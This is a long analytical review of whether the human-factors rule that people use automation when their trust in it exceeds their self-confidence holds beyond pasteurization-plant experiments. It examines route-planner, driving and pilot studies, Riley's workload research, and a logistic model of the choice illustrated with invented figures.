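# Whether the trust versus self-confidence rule generalizes beyond process control

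## The rule and the pasteurization-plant experiments behind it

The trust versus self-confidence rule comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. According to the rule, people who can either do a job by hand or leave it to automation tend to choose the automation when they trust it more than their own ability, and to do the job themselves when they trust it less. John Lee, then a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, and his supervisor Neville Moray developed the rule in the early 1990s from experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Other researchers have since looked for the same pattern among drivers, pilots and people who take advice from AI systems. Those settings differ from the plant in the task, the people and the kind of system they work with, so the plant results are only limited evidence that the rule holds there.

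### A choice between two controllers

Process control means keeping a continuous industrial process, such as heating juice or making paper, within the limits needed for a good product. In an automated plant, controllers make most of the adjustments to pumps, valves and heaters as temperatures and flows drift. A human operator supervises and can usually make any of these adjustments manually instead. Engineers call the division of this work between person and machine the allocation of function. Where the operator can change the allocation during a shift, they must repeatedly choose whether to leave a pump on automatic or run it manually.

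Operators sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers and lost some of the benefit of automation.

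Trust was an obvious candidate to explain such choices. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an automated system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance, which some authors call dependence, is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. People do not always rely on automation they trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

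The early plant data gave a more basic reason to doubt that trust was enough. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collects published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation. It lists −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17 for Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, which had 18 participants. All three are slightly negative, and none differs reliably from zero in a sample of that size, whereas they should be clearly positive if trust alone drove the choice. Muir and Moray found correlations of −0.16 and 0.71 in two experiments with six people each, which mostly shows how much correlations can vary in such small samples.

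A rating of trust in automation doesn't measure how confident operators are in their own manual control. One operator might rate her trust in the automatic pump at 7 out of 10 and her own skill with the pump at 9, while another rates the automatic pump at 5 and his own skill at 2. She trusts the automation more than he does, but she has more reason to run the pump by hand because she trusts her own skill even more.

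In this literature, self-confidence is a person's rating of their own ability to do the same task without the automation. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, treat it as a state that changes from moment to moment, unlike self-efficacy, which they describe as an enduring trait. A questionnaire about how capable someone generally feels may therefore be a poor measure of their confidence in running the steam pump after ten minutes of trouble with it.

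### What operators did in the plant

Lee and Moray's plant was a microworld, a simplified version of a real system that keeps only the essential parts. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, setting each to automatic or manual. They ran 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. After every trial, participants rated their trust on a 10-point scale. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after the faults.

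Running such a plant by hand takes skill. In a later version, which Gao and Lee describe, operators tried to produce as much orange juice as possible without burning or recirculating it. The simulation used realistic heat-transfer equations and included time lags, so operators saw the effect of a correction only after a delay. People could therefore be good or bad at manual control and could know how well they were doing.

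Lee and Moray proposed from their 1992 results that operators weigh trust in the automatic controllers against confidence in their own manual control. To test this, Lee (1992) collected both ratings in a series of four plant experiments, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. In the second experiment he predicted each operator's use of the three automatic controllers with a time-series model, which uses earlier trials to help predict later ones. Trust, self-confidence and a constant bias for each individual accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. Those figures are high for behavioural data, but they describe the fit of a model that also included each person's bias. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults and showed that the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, which suggests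 that the biases were more than leftover error. Lee and Moray published their main account of self-confidence and reliance in 1994.

The two ratings also seem to have different causes. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management (ATM) organisation, says that properties of the system, such as a diagnosis that looks false, reduce trust, while an operator's own experience of accidents reduces self-confidence. If that is right, improving the automation changes trust but not self-confidence.

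*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, a conference paper by Lee and Moray (1992), reports a further plant result that complicates the rule. When disturbances spoiled operators' manual control, very few switched to automatic. Most continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the plant. When faults disabled the automatic controller instead, operators did switch to manual. Effort could not explain the difference, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. Lee and Moray concluded that operators had a bias towards persisting with manual control. In the rest of this report, manual bias means a tendency to keep doing the task oneself even when trust and self-confidence are equal.

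### The rule as a formula

Write T for the trust rating and SC for the self-confidence rating, both on the same scale. The quantity of interest is the trust-minus-self-confidence difference, T − SC. A straight line is a poor description of how use depends on it, because operators seldom split a trial between the two modes. According to Gao and Lee, earlier plant studies had found that an S-shaped logistic curve did better. In one common notation the curve is:

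P(automatic control) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b(T − SC))))

The parameter b measures how sensitive the choice is to the difference between trust (T) and self-confidence (SC). When b is zero, the ratings don't affect the choice. When b is very large, the curve is nearly a step, and a tiny difference between the ratings determines the choice. The parameter a is the bias that remains when the two ratings are equal. A negative a means a bias towards manual control, since the probability of automatic control is then below one half at T = SC, and a positive a means a bias towards automation.

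As an illustration, with invented values, take a = −0.5 and b = 0.8:

| T − SC | a + b(T − SC) | Probability of automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.1 | about 11% |
| 0 | −0.5 | about 38% |
| 2 | 1.1 | about 75% |

This operator has even odds of using the automation only when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.5/0.8, or roughly 0.6 of a rating point. Each further point of trust over self-confidence multiplies those odds by about 2.2. The popular version of the rule, that people use automation whenever trust exceeds self-confidence, is the special case with no bias and a very large b.

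The value of a can be positive, even in a pasteurization plant. Gao and Lee built a computer model of the operator's decision and fitted the same kind of curve to its output. In the notation above, they got a b of 5.13 and an a of about 0.46, so their simulated operators chose automatic control about 61% of the time when trust and self-confidence were equal. (Their b is much larger than the 0.8 in the example because their ratings run roughly from 0 to 1.) They built in this bias towards automatic control because plant data, including Lee and Moray's from 1994, had shown it. The bias is hard to reconcile with the operators who stayed in manual until the plant failed. The starting mode may be part of the explanation, since trials in the data that Gao and Lee modelled began under automatic control. The sign of a seems to depend on the particular set-up and people, so it can't be assumed to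 stay the same in another task.

The formula also leaves out the operator's past use of automation. Lee and Moray found that the use of automatic control depended on the current difference between trust and self-confidence, the individual's bias, and how much the person had used automatic control before, an effect they called inertia. Gao and Lee reproduce this with a threshold. Their simulated operator stays in automatic mode until self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, then stays in manual until trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. Between these two points, the mode depends on history, so two people with identical ratings can be using different modes. The simulation did not match real operators when the margin was zero, because simulated operators switched rapidly back and forth within a trial, or when it was very wide, because they never changed their first choice.

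Inertia can also reinforce itself. Operators can see how well some automation works only while it is running, so an operator who has switched it off gets no evidence that it has improved. Gao and Lee suggest this as a reason trust in the 1992 plant did not fully recover when the pump became more reliable. For anyone testing the rule elsewhere, a single choice is therefore a different kind of evidence from a long run of choices, because a person who makes only one decision has no habit to overcome.

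### Switching automation on and taking its advice

The plant controllers are discretionary automation, which a person can switch on or off. Much of the later research concerns advisory automation, which is always present and gives recommendations that the person accepts or rejects case by case. Patton, who calls the always-present kind static, argues that findings from one kind may not apply to the other.

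In a memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 participants studied a set of pictures. In each of 40 later trials, they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered and rated their confidence in that pick. A decision aid then recommended the left or the right picture, and they gave a final answer. Participants never handed the task over. They had both their own answer and the aid's before giving a final one, whereas a plant operator commits to a mode before finding out how it will perform over the next few minutes. The relevant self-confidence may also shift from confidence in one's ability at the task to confidence about a particular picture.

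Reliance is also harder to observe when the aid only gives advice. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time alone, the aid is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The participant could ignore the aid completely and still agree with it on 62% of trials. A switch set to automatic is a much less ambiguous sign of reliance. Some systems fall in between. In one of Patton's experiments, participants chose whether to turn on an alert that told them when to dispatch a truck, but they still had to dispatch it themselves.

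### What "the rule generalizes" can mean

Claims that the rule generalizes come in three strengths, and evidence for the weakest often passes for evidence for the others.

The weakest form of generalization is that the effect has the same direction in a new task, so people use the automation more as T − SC rises and b is positive. This is easy to test and easy to satisfy. If a stays at −0.5 in the illustration but b falls from 0.8 to 0.08, moving the difference from −2 to 2 raises the probability of automatic control only from about 34% to about 42%, an effect a designer could ignore.

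A stronger claim is that the same logistic curve in T − SC holds across settings, so researchers could estimate a and b in one setting and use those values in another. This requires comparable rating scales, and one extra point of trust must have exactly the same effect as one point less of self-confidence. Subtracting one rating from the other assumes the two effects are equal without testing it.

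The third claim is that the difference between trust and self-confidence still predicts better than other measures. That advantage made the plant result interesting, since trust alone had predicted so badly there. Testing the claim requires measuring the alternatives in the same study, such as trust alone, self-confidence alone or perceived workload. Overlap between the ratings makes the comparison harder. Lee and Moray treated trust and self-confidence as separate constructs, but *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* argues that they probably are not independent, because self-confidence is closely tied to ability. In the memory experiment, a correct recommendation raised trust more when participants had picked the wrong picture on their own, so their own performance affected how they rated the machine.

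## The case that the rule holds elsewhere: route planning and driving

The formula has no terms specific to process control, so if people choose between themselves and a machine by comparing their confidence in each, they should do the same wherever they can either do a job or hand it over. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998), Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz argued that a driver who gets advice from a navigation system faces much the same decision as a plant operator, because each either lets the automation decide or decides alone. The best evidence that the rule generalizes comes from experiments with a laboratory route planner and with simulated drives through a familiar and an unfamiliar city.

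### Planning routes by hand or by machine

In *The effects of errors on system trust, self-confidence*, De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) gave people a route planner with a manual and an automatic mode. Participants planned 10 routes in each mode and chose the mode themselves for 6 more. The experimenters varied the error rate separately in each mode, so a participant could have a dependable automatic mode but do badly by hand, or the reverse.

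The plant studies had also introduced faults into either the manual or the automatic mode, but how well someone ran the plant by hand still depended heavily on skill. An operator with low self-confidence might have been a poor operator, with good reason to prefer the automatic controller. Controlling the manual error rate makes manual performance depend less on skill. If people who met more manual errors end up less confident, the errors are the likely cause, and the experimenters can test whether the lost confidence affects which mode people choose when they are free to decide.

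As expected, automation errors lowered trust and manual errors lowered self-confidence, although the second effect was weaker. The free choices also fitted the rule. Patton, reviewing the experiment, groups it with the plant studies as a case where people used automation less when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. The result meets the weakest standard of generalization, that b is positive, in a task with no continuous process to control and no physical plant to damage.

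The trust half of the rule got more support than the self-confidence half, however. According to Patton, participants chose the automatic mode more often when it was more reliable, but those who had done worse by hand were no more likely to choose it than those who had done well. The same was true in the plant, where automation faults led operators to switch modes but trouble in manual control mostly did not.

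The rule is consistent with this result if poor manual performance barely changes self-confidence, because a small change in self-confidence should produce only a small change in choice. The weak effect of manual errors on self-confidence supports this explanation, but it also means that the experiment tested the effect of trust much more rigorously than the effect of self-confidence. The evidence that self-confidence affects the choice comes more from differences between people than from experimental manipulation, and people who differ in self-confidence may differ in other ways too.

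A mediation analysis is a statistical test of whether one variable affects another through a third. Here it would test whether errors change participants' ratings of trust and self-confidence, and whether those ratings change their choice of mode. If so, the effect of errors on choice should shrink or vanish once the analysis accounts for the ratings. Planner errors changed both trust and choice, so trust could explain their effect on choice. Manual errors made no clear overall difference to choice, which leaves little for self-confidence to explain. Even a positive result would not prove that the ratings affect choice, because the experimenters controlled the errors but not the ratings. Participants might remember which mode failed more often and use that memory both to rate their trust and self-confidence and to choose a mode.

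De Vries and colleagues also found a manual bias: participants leaned towards planning routes themselves. This is more informative than a similar bias in the plant because participants had equal practice in both modes and chose a mode afresh for each route, so neither an inherited starting mode nor the effort of switching mid-process is an obvious explanation. In the formula, this bias is a negative a, whereas Gao and Lee's simulated operators had a positive a. T − SC therefore works in the same direction in both settings, but the preferred mode when the two ratings are equal differs.

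Patton notes that the order of practice also mattered, with T − SC lower among participants who had used the automatic mode first than among those who had started by hand. She compares this with a result from Moray and colleagues (2000), whose operators were more confident in their own performance if they had done the task manually before using the automation. That higher self-confidence would, on its own, make T − SC lower for people who started manually, the opposite of the route-planning result. Either trust shifted too or order works differently in different tasks. In both cases the ratings depend on more than the number of errors, so a designer could not work out T − SC from the reliability figures alone.

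### When other people's opinions change trust

In the 2003 experiment, trust changed because participants saw the planner make mistakes. People also form opinions of a product from what others tell them. The rule predicts that if a recommendation raises trust and leaves self-confidence unchanged, people will use the automation more.

De Vries and Midden (2008), in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, tested whether second-hand information affects people's trust in a system and their choice to use it. In their first experiment, participants read a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a route planner, supposedly endorsed by either a majority or a minority of other people. They could see the planner's routes on screen but never learned whether the routes were good. Favourable evaluations raised trust and unfavourable ones lowered it, but neither changed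 how often participants chose the automatic mode. Whether a majority or a minority endorsed the evaluation had no effect on trust or choice.

In the second experiment, De Vries and Midden removed the route display and varied only the consensus (whether a majority or a minority liked the planner). This time consensus changed both trust and the choice of mode. De Vries and Midden suggest that the routes shown in the first experiment interfered with the consensus cue by giving people their own basis for judging the planner.

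An earlier experiment in De Vries and Midden's *Modeling the antecedents of system trust* supports that suggestion. Dutch students used four route planners to send imaginary cars across London. They could stake credits on each route, and believed this would affect their pay. They rated their trust in each planner on a 7-point scale before and after using it. Before use, they trusted planners with majority support more than planners with minority support. This difference disappeared when a planner's routes consistently favoured main roads but remained when the routes looked random, so a visible pattern was enough to displace other people's opinions. Participants also trusted the consistent planners more, although consistency was no evidence that the routes were fast and few of them can have known London traffic well enough to judge. The paper reports 24 participants, but most of its statistical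 tests have the degrees of freedom that 32 would produce.

The students in London had no manual mode, so their results concern trust but do not test the rule. Those results help explain why consensus failed in the first experiment of 2008, but not why the written evaluations in that experiment changed trust without changing the choice.

The change in trust may have been too small to produce a detectable change in behaviour. For the illustrative operator in the first section (a = −0.5, b = 0.8), increasing T − SC from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance of choosing automation from about 38% to about 48%. With one choice per person, an experiment would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Collecting several choices from each person would help, but less than collecting the same number from different people, because individuals tend to repeat their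 choices. The rule is therefore compatible with a reliable change in trust ratings and no detectable change in a yes-or-no choice.

The other, more damaging possibility is that trust ratings may combine what people have heard with what they have seen, while the choice of mode depends mostly on what they have seen. In that case, one point of trust gained from a recommendation would affect the choice less than one point gained from watching the planner work, and no single value of b could describe both. The second experiment limits this objection, since second-hand information did change the choice when participants had no other information. But the formula has a single term for trust, whatever its source. The 2008 results give some reason to think that the source matters, and they count against the stronger claim that researchers can estimate the curve in one setting and apply it in another.

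### Drivers in a city they know and a city they don't

The route-planner experiments changed people's trust more successfully than their self-confidence. Kantowitz and his colleagues found a way to vary self-confidence without changing the automation, by using a familiar city and an unfamiliar one. People who have driven around Seattle for years should be more confident choosing their own routes there than in a city they have never seen.

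The experiment used 48 drivers aged 18 to 35 who had lived in Seattle for nearly 11 years on average. One screen of the simulator played real traffic video as if through a windscreen, and a touch screen displayed a map. Drivers made four trips, two in Seattle and two in an invented place called New City. New City had the same road network as Seattle, rotated by 90 degrees, with footage from elsewhere in northwest Washington. In earlier studies, Bonsall and Parry (1991) found that drivers accepted less advice as they got to know an artificial network, while Allen and colleagues (1991) found no effect of familiarity in a real one. Those results were hard to compare because the networks had different layouts, so this experiment used the same layout for both places.

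Each trip had seven stretches of road. Drivers had to request a traffic report before entering each stretch, but they could ignore the report. They started each trip with a potential $15 bonus. A slower choice cost between 5 cents and $2.14, and running into heavy traffic cost half of the remaining bonus. On the first two trips, every report was correct. On the last two, half of the drivers got correct reports on five of the seven stretches (71%) and the other half on three (43%). After every stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 100.

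Before running the experiment, Kantowitz and colleagues predicted from the plant work that drivers would accept more advice in an unfamiliar city than in a familiar one if their self-confidence was lower there and their trust was the same in both. As the prediction required, self-confidence was lower in New City, the unfamiliar city (71.7, against 76.6 in Seattle), and trust did not differ reliably between the two, so T − SC was higher in New City. Drivers' behaviour also fit the prediction, since with fully accurate reports they lost $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They had not asked for fewer reports in Seattle, so they seem to have made less use of the ones they received there.

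Accuracy affected T − SC through trust, which fell after a wrong report and recovered after correct ones, though less strongly for drivers whose information was 43% accurate. In that group, average T − SC dropped below zero on the last two trips. With the two accuracy groups combined, the average was negative only for inaccurate reports in Seattle, where drivers had the most confidence in their own knowledge. Kantowitz and colleagues concluded that drivers will tolerate some error, and that a navigation system for private cars will have to be more accurate than one for rental cars, because owners mostly drive on roads they already know.

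This is the clearest evidence for the self-confidence half of the rule outside process control. A change in the setting altered self-confidence, left trust roughly unchanged, and coincided with a change in the use of advice. The change is modest. Five points out of 100 is half a point on a ten-point scale, and the loss of $1.67 per trip is about a ninth of the bonus.

The study links ratings to behaviour only indirectly. Kantowitz and colleagues assume the rule when they describe T − SC as an indicator of acceptance of automation. They analysed the effects of city and report accuracy on the ratings and, separately, on the money lost, but they did not report whether the drivers with the lowest T − SC were the ones who ignored the reports. Two averages that move together across cities are weaker evidence than a correlation across people or choices. Drivers might also rely on remembered traffic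 on familiar streets, whatever they think of their own ability.

Another of their measures fits the rule badly. Before each trip, drivers drew the route they would normally take, or thought they might take. On the first and last trips, they kept to 48.2% of that route in Seattle and 66.7% in New City. Kantowitz and colleagues read this as consistent with greater self-confidence in familiar places. But drivers who trust their own judgement over the machine's should stay closer to their own plans. Local knowledge may instead have made it easier to improvise, in which case departing from the plan is weak evidence of whether a driver accepted advice.

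Kantowitz and colleagues also warned that the difference score, T − SC, was less well behaved than either trust or self-confidence alone. Both accuracy groups received perfect information on the second trip, but their T − SC scores diverged there, while trust alone did not show the same divergence. Subtracting one noisy rating from another can combine their errors. The researchers also noted that people may trust automation because they have already decided to use it, rather than the other way around.

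### Drivers who can switch the automation on

A navigation system only advises the driver. Automated driving is more like process control, because the driver can engage the system, watch it work and take back control. The rule should therefore be easy to test there, but recent driving studies have mostly measured trust alongside variables other than self-confidence.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive a simulated car that could steer itself and control its speed. Participants could switch the automation on and off once it became available. The route passed through construction zones, where traffic had to merge around workers. The simulation paused at intersections, and drivers rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident. The automation never failed, but nobody had told participants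 that it wouldn't.

For each driver, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted a model in which the automation is on whenever at least one of three conditions holds:

T > θ_T, or R < θ_R, or W > θ_W

T is trust, R is perceived risk, W is workload and each θ is a threshold estimated separately for each driver. Trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most drivers' switching. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because nobody had a second task. The model fitted several drivers well, although the test used the same drives used to estimate the thresholds.

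The model omits self-confidence, but that is not evidence against the rule. Suppose a driver follows the rule and switches the automation on when T − SC exceeds some margin m. That is the same as switching it on when T exceeds SC + m. If her self-confidence stays constant during the drive, SC + m is a fixed number, and fitting the model would estimate it as θ_T. The rule and the model make different predictions only when self-confidence changes, as it might at a construction zone. Jeevanandam and Jain asked participants to rate their ability in the simulator only once, before the main drive, and did not use the answers in the model. Of the eight models of reliance they compare, two include self-confidence, one of them Gao and Lee's, but none of the four driving models does.

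The conference paper *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how drivers' moment-to-moment trust in vehicle automation relates to the missing variable, self-confidence. The title indicates that this is confidence in monitoring the automation, whereas the rule concerns confidence in doing the task without it. The two could have opposite effects on use, because a driver who is sure of her own steering has a reason to leave the automation off, while one who is sure she would notice its mistakes in time has a reason to turn it on. Using confidence in monitoring as SC in the formula could therefore make the rule appear to fail, or even to reverse, when drivers were acting sensibly.

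Some driving research measures self-efficacy, a general and enduring belief in one's own skill that Gao and Lee distinguish from momentary self-confidence. *Assessing How Driving Self-Efficacy Influences Situational Trust in Driver Assist Technologies* asked 101 participants to read ten short traffic scenarios and report how far they would trust one of five driver-assistance features in each. Their trust depended on the combination of the feature and the complexity of the traffic. Because participants never had to decide whether to use a feature, the study can show how beliefs about one's own driving relate to trust, but not how either affects reliance.

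A single pair of ratings may be too coarse for a modern car. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which discusses AI agents that converse with drivers as well as help drive, treats reported trust, the intention to delegate and actual use as separate measures. It adds that a general trust rating can hide different levels of reliance on different functions, and that confidence earned through good advice might lead drivers to rely more on the automated driving. A driver might trust the car more than herself to keep its lane, but trust herself more to choose the route. T − SC would then differ between the two functions, and an average would predict neither whether she lets the car steer nor whether she follows its directions.

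## The case that circumstances decide: Riley's experiments with students and pilots

People can hand a job to a machine for reasons other than trust in it or doubt about themselves. A driver who thinks she steers better than her car does may still switch on the automation because she is tired. Victor Riley, a human factors researcher at the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis, treated trust and self-confidence as two of many influences on automation use. The others included workload, risk, task complexity, fatigue, skill and uncertainty about whether the automation is working. In the mid-1990s he tested parts of this theory with students and pilots.

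Riley could accept that people use automation more as trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) rises. But his view is harder to reconcile with using the curve from one setting to predict automation use in another, because the two settings will usually differ in workload, risk and many other factors.

### A model with many inputs

Riley (1995) wrote *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* for people who design and certify flight decks. He warned that problems with automation use can be subtle but severe, because designers may not foresee how the operator, the system and the environment will interact. Pilots might rely on a system too much or too little, and he wanted designers to understand how pilots decide whether to use it.

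Riley drew his theory as a diagram, with arrows running from factors to the decision to use automation. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a book on human factors in air traffic control, reprints it. Solid arrows mark influences that experiments support, and dashed arrows mark possible influences that still lack evidence. The Council credits both Lee and Moray's studies and Riley's with finding that self-confidence changes how much trust matters. It reports Riley's suggestion that risk might change how people weigh trust against self-confidence. The Council calls the diagram only a general overview and wants studies of more realistic tasks to validate it.

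In the logistic formula from the first section, a circumstance such as heavy workload could raise a, by pushing people towards automation whatever their ratings, or change b, by making the ratings matter more or less. It could also change the ratings themselves, for instance by making an overloaded operator less sure of her own skill, and then the formula would need no new term. The table shows the illustrative operator (a = −0.5, b = 0.8) with invented effects of workload on a and b.

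| T − SC | Normal workload | Heavy workload raises a by 0.6 | Heavy workload halves b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| 0 | 38% | 52% | 38% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% | 57% |

If heavy workload instead lowered self-confidence by 0.75 of a point without changing a or b, the probability in each row would change by the same amount as if a had risen by 0.6. An experimenter who records only how often people use the automation can't tell these two explanations apart.

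### Sorting letters from numbers

Riley used much simpler tasks than running a plant. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes two computer tasks in which undergraduates classified characters as letters or numbers and corrected random disturbances that moved a marker away from its target. The students could give the classification task to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Riley also varied workload and uncertainty, and measured the proportion of participants who used the automation.

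Students need little training for a task this simple, and no time lags hide the effects of what they do. But almost anyone can tell a letter from a number, so most participants had little reason to doubt themselves. An automated classifier that is right half the time does no better than a coin toss, and even one that is right 90% of the time probably does worse than a person who has time to look. The main reason to use it was to free attention for the marker. T − SC compares trust and self-confidence for a single task and has no term for how delegating that task helps with another. If workload affects the choice independently of the ratings, the effect should appear in a set-up like this.

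The students made little use of the automation. According to Gawron, the proportion using it ranged from 35% under normal conditions to 50% under high workload. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that Riley's students favoured manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy. This looks like the manual bias that De Vries and colleagues found with their route planner. But the students may also have been following the rule, if most of them trusted their own classifications more than the automation. We can't tell which explanation is right from usage figures alone.

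According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Riley's data also showed that people were more likely to over-rely on the more reliable automation. The rule would easily explain this, since better performance should raise trust.

Reviewers describe the effect of workload differently. The National Research Council concluded that Riley's students and pilots showed little, if any, tendency to choose automation more often when their workload was higher. It reports the same for an experiment by Harris and colleagues (1993), in which non-pilots did aviation-like tasks. Gawron's figures, however, show a rise of 15 percentage points in automation use.

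Both descriptions could be accurate. Gawron gives no sample sizes. With 30 people under normal workload and another 30 under high workload, for example, a gap of 15 points or more would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time even if workload had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 35% and 50%, Riley would have needed roughly 170 people in each condition, or fewer if everyone worked under both. In a small experiment, a 15-point rise that isn't statistically reliable is therefore weak evidence either way about whether workload matters.

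According to Patton, Riley found that self-confidence ratings influenced automation use, while people's manual accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. The Council reports the same results for self-confidence and difficulty, though Gawron's percentages leave some doubt about difficulty. The finding on accuracy is plausible but may reflect the task more than the role of accuracy. If nearly everyone classified characters almost perfectly, accuracy varied too little to predict automation use. Self-confidence could still vary, because two people with the same score can feel more or less confident.

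A harder task can also leave the choice unchanged without contradicting the rule. If the added difficulty lowers trust and self-confidence equally, T − SC stays the same. To find out whether that happened, an experimenter has to collect both ratings at each level of difficulty.

Later authors cite Riley's work under several dates, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. The National Research Council cites his 1994 work for the findings on workload and automation failures and for the diagram of the revised theory. Gawron takes similar findings from a 1996 book chapter, *Operator Reliance on Automation*, which also contains a diagram of the theory. Dzindolet and colleagues cite the 1994 work for the effect of reliability and the 1996 chapter for the students' preference for manual control. The overlap suggests that the 1994 and 1996 publications report largely the same experiments,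 so the chapter should not count as a replication. The 1995 paper for flight-deck designers is about how pilots decide whether to use automation. In another study, published in 1993, Riley and colleagues put pilots in an airliner simulator and asked for their reasons.

### When the automation failed

A failure should lower trust, and under the rule, lower trust should reduce use. Gawron reports that the proportion of students using the automation did not fall after it failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure period. The National Research Council says that neither group delayed turning the automation on after a failure, and that both kept relying on it while it was failing.

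The inertia that Lee and Moray found in the plant would explain why someone left the automation on, but not why people turned it on without delay after a failure, since that required them to act.

Another possibility is that trust barely fell. The Council found Riley's result surprising because earlier plant studies had suggested that trust recovers slowly after a fault. It proposed that people may come to depend on automation that is highly reliable overall, so that an occasional failure does little to their trust unless the failure lasts. The Council also thought it might matter how easily people can notice what the automation is doing, how easily they can switch it on and off, and how complex the task is. It cites an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) in which an automated engine monitor suffered a simulated catastrophic failure. Participants kept relying on it for a while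 afterwards, but less than people did when the automation was more reliable.

Uncertainty about the state of the automation, one of the factors in Riley's theory, could produce the same behaviour. Suppose that an aid is right 90% of the time when it works and 50% of the time when it has failed, and that a participant initially sees a 5% chance (an invented figure) that it has failed. By Bayes' theorem, one wrong answer should raise that to about 21%, and a second in a row to about 57%. Leaving the aid on after a single mistake is therefore reasonable. The calculation assumes that the participant notices the mistake. Parasuraman and his colleagues found that people were very good at detecting automation failures when monitoring was their only job, but worse when they also had manual tasks. A participant busy with the marker might miss a run of wrong classifications and have no reason to lower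 her trust.

These explanations have different consequences for the rule. If trust stayed high because people did not recognise the failure, their continued use of the automation fits the rule, and uncertainty affected use through trust. If trust fell but use did not, something else controlled the choice. Deciding between the explanations requires comparing the same people's trust ratings from before and after the failure with their behaviour.

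Gawron's results don't show whether pilots relied on the automation more or less than students did, because the figures for the two groups measure different things. She reports that the proportion of students using the automation didn't fall, whereas her figure for the pilots is the one third who kept using it throughout the failure. The other two thirds may have switched it off, or some of them may not have been using it at the time. The precision of the one third is also unknown. If there were 15 pilots, for example, 5 out of 15 would be compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

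The reported similarities between students and pilots are easier to interpret. Neither group responded much to higher task demands, and neither waited long before using the automation again. This is modest evidence that the behaviour isn't peculiar to undergraduates. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because the pilots were as new to sorting letters from numbers as the students were. Thousands of hours with an autopilot may shape pilots' general attitudes to automation, but they give no knowledge of this system and little reason for extra confidence in the manual task.

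### The reasons pilots give

The 1993 simulator study came closer to pilots' real work. Riley and his colleagues had pilots fly several scenarios in a simulated Airbus A320 and examined their use of the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust), the flight management system (which handles navigation and planning) and the flight director (which displays steering guidance). According to the National Research Council, the pilots named workload and the urgency of the situation as the two most important factors in choosing to use automation.

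These answers seem to favour Riley over the rule, but people who explain a choice tend to mention whatever changed just before it. A pilot's trust in a certified autopilot probably stays much the same through one flight, while workload may change from minute to minute. Workload would then explain when she engaged the autopilot, and trust might explain why she was willing to engage it at all. A second pilot who trusted it less might wait for a much heavier workload. Asking pilots for their most important reason won't reveal this effect of trust.

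The answers also concern perceived workload, whereas the laboratory experiments manipulated task load. Making a task objectively harder for a few minutes may not make participants feel overloaded. The Council suggested that workload might affect automation use only when it lasts, and noted that participants in Riley's experiments and in those of Harris and colleagues mentioned fatigue as a reason for choosing automation. Later experiments have separated some of these influences. In one, USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that the type of subtask predicted army aviators' use of automation but trust ratings did not.

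Pilots disagree about whether automation reduces workload. In a survey by Wiener (1988) of airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, a third agreed that it does and an equal number disagreed. The flight management system usually makes navigation easier, but when air traffic control assigns a different runway during the final approach, the crew have to reprogram it when they have the least time.

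Heavy workload can therefore make pilots either more or less likely to use automation. It makes help more valuable, but it also leaves less attention for setting the automation up and deciding whether it is worth using. Human factors researchers call the effort of making that decision cognitive overhead. The Council suggested that many busy operators may avoid automation for this reason even when it is reliable and they generally trust it. If some people respond to workload by switching automation on and others by leaving it off, the average effect could be close to zero even though workload affects nearly everyone's choice.

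Pilots sometimes cannot choose whether to use automation. To override certain automated functions on the A320, they have to disable large parts of the flight control or flight management systems, so in practice they use those functions whether they want to or not. This matters because, in a survey by McClumpha and James (1994), A320 pilots trusted their aircraft's automation less than pilots of the less advanced A310 trusted theirs. Airline policy or regulations may also require pilots to use a system they distrust. The rule describes automation that people can choose whether to use, so heavy use of a compulsory system is not evidence for or against it.

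### Why individual choices are hard to predict

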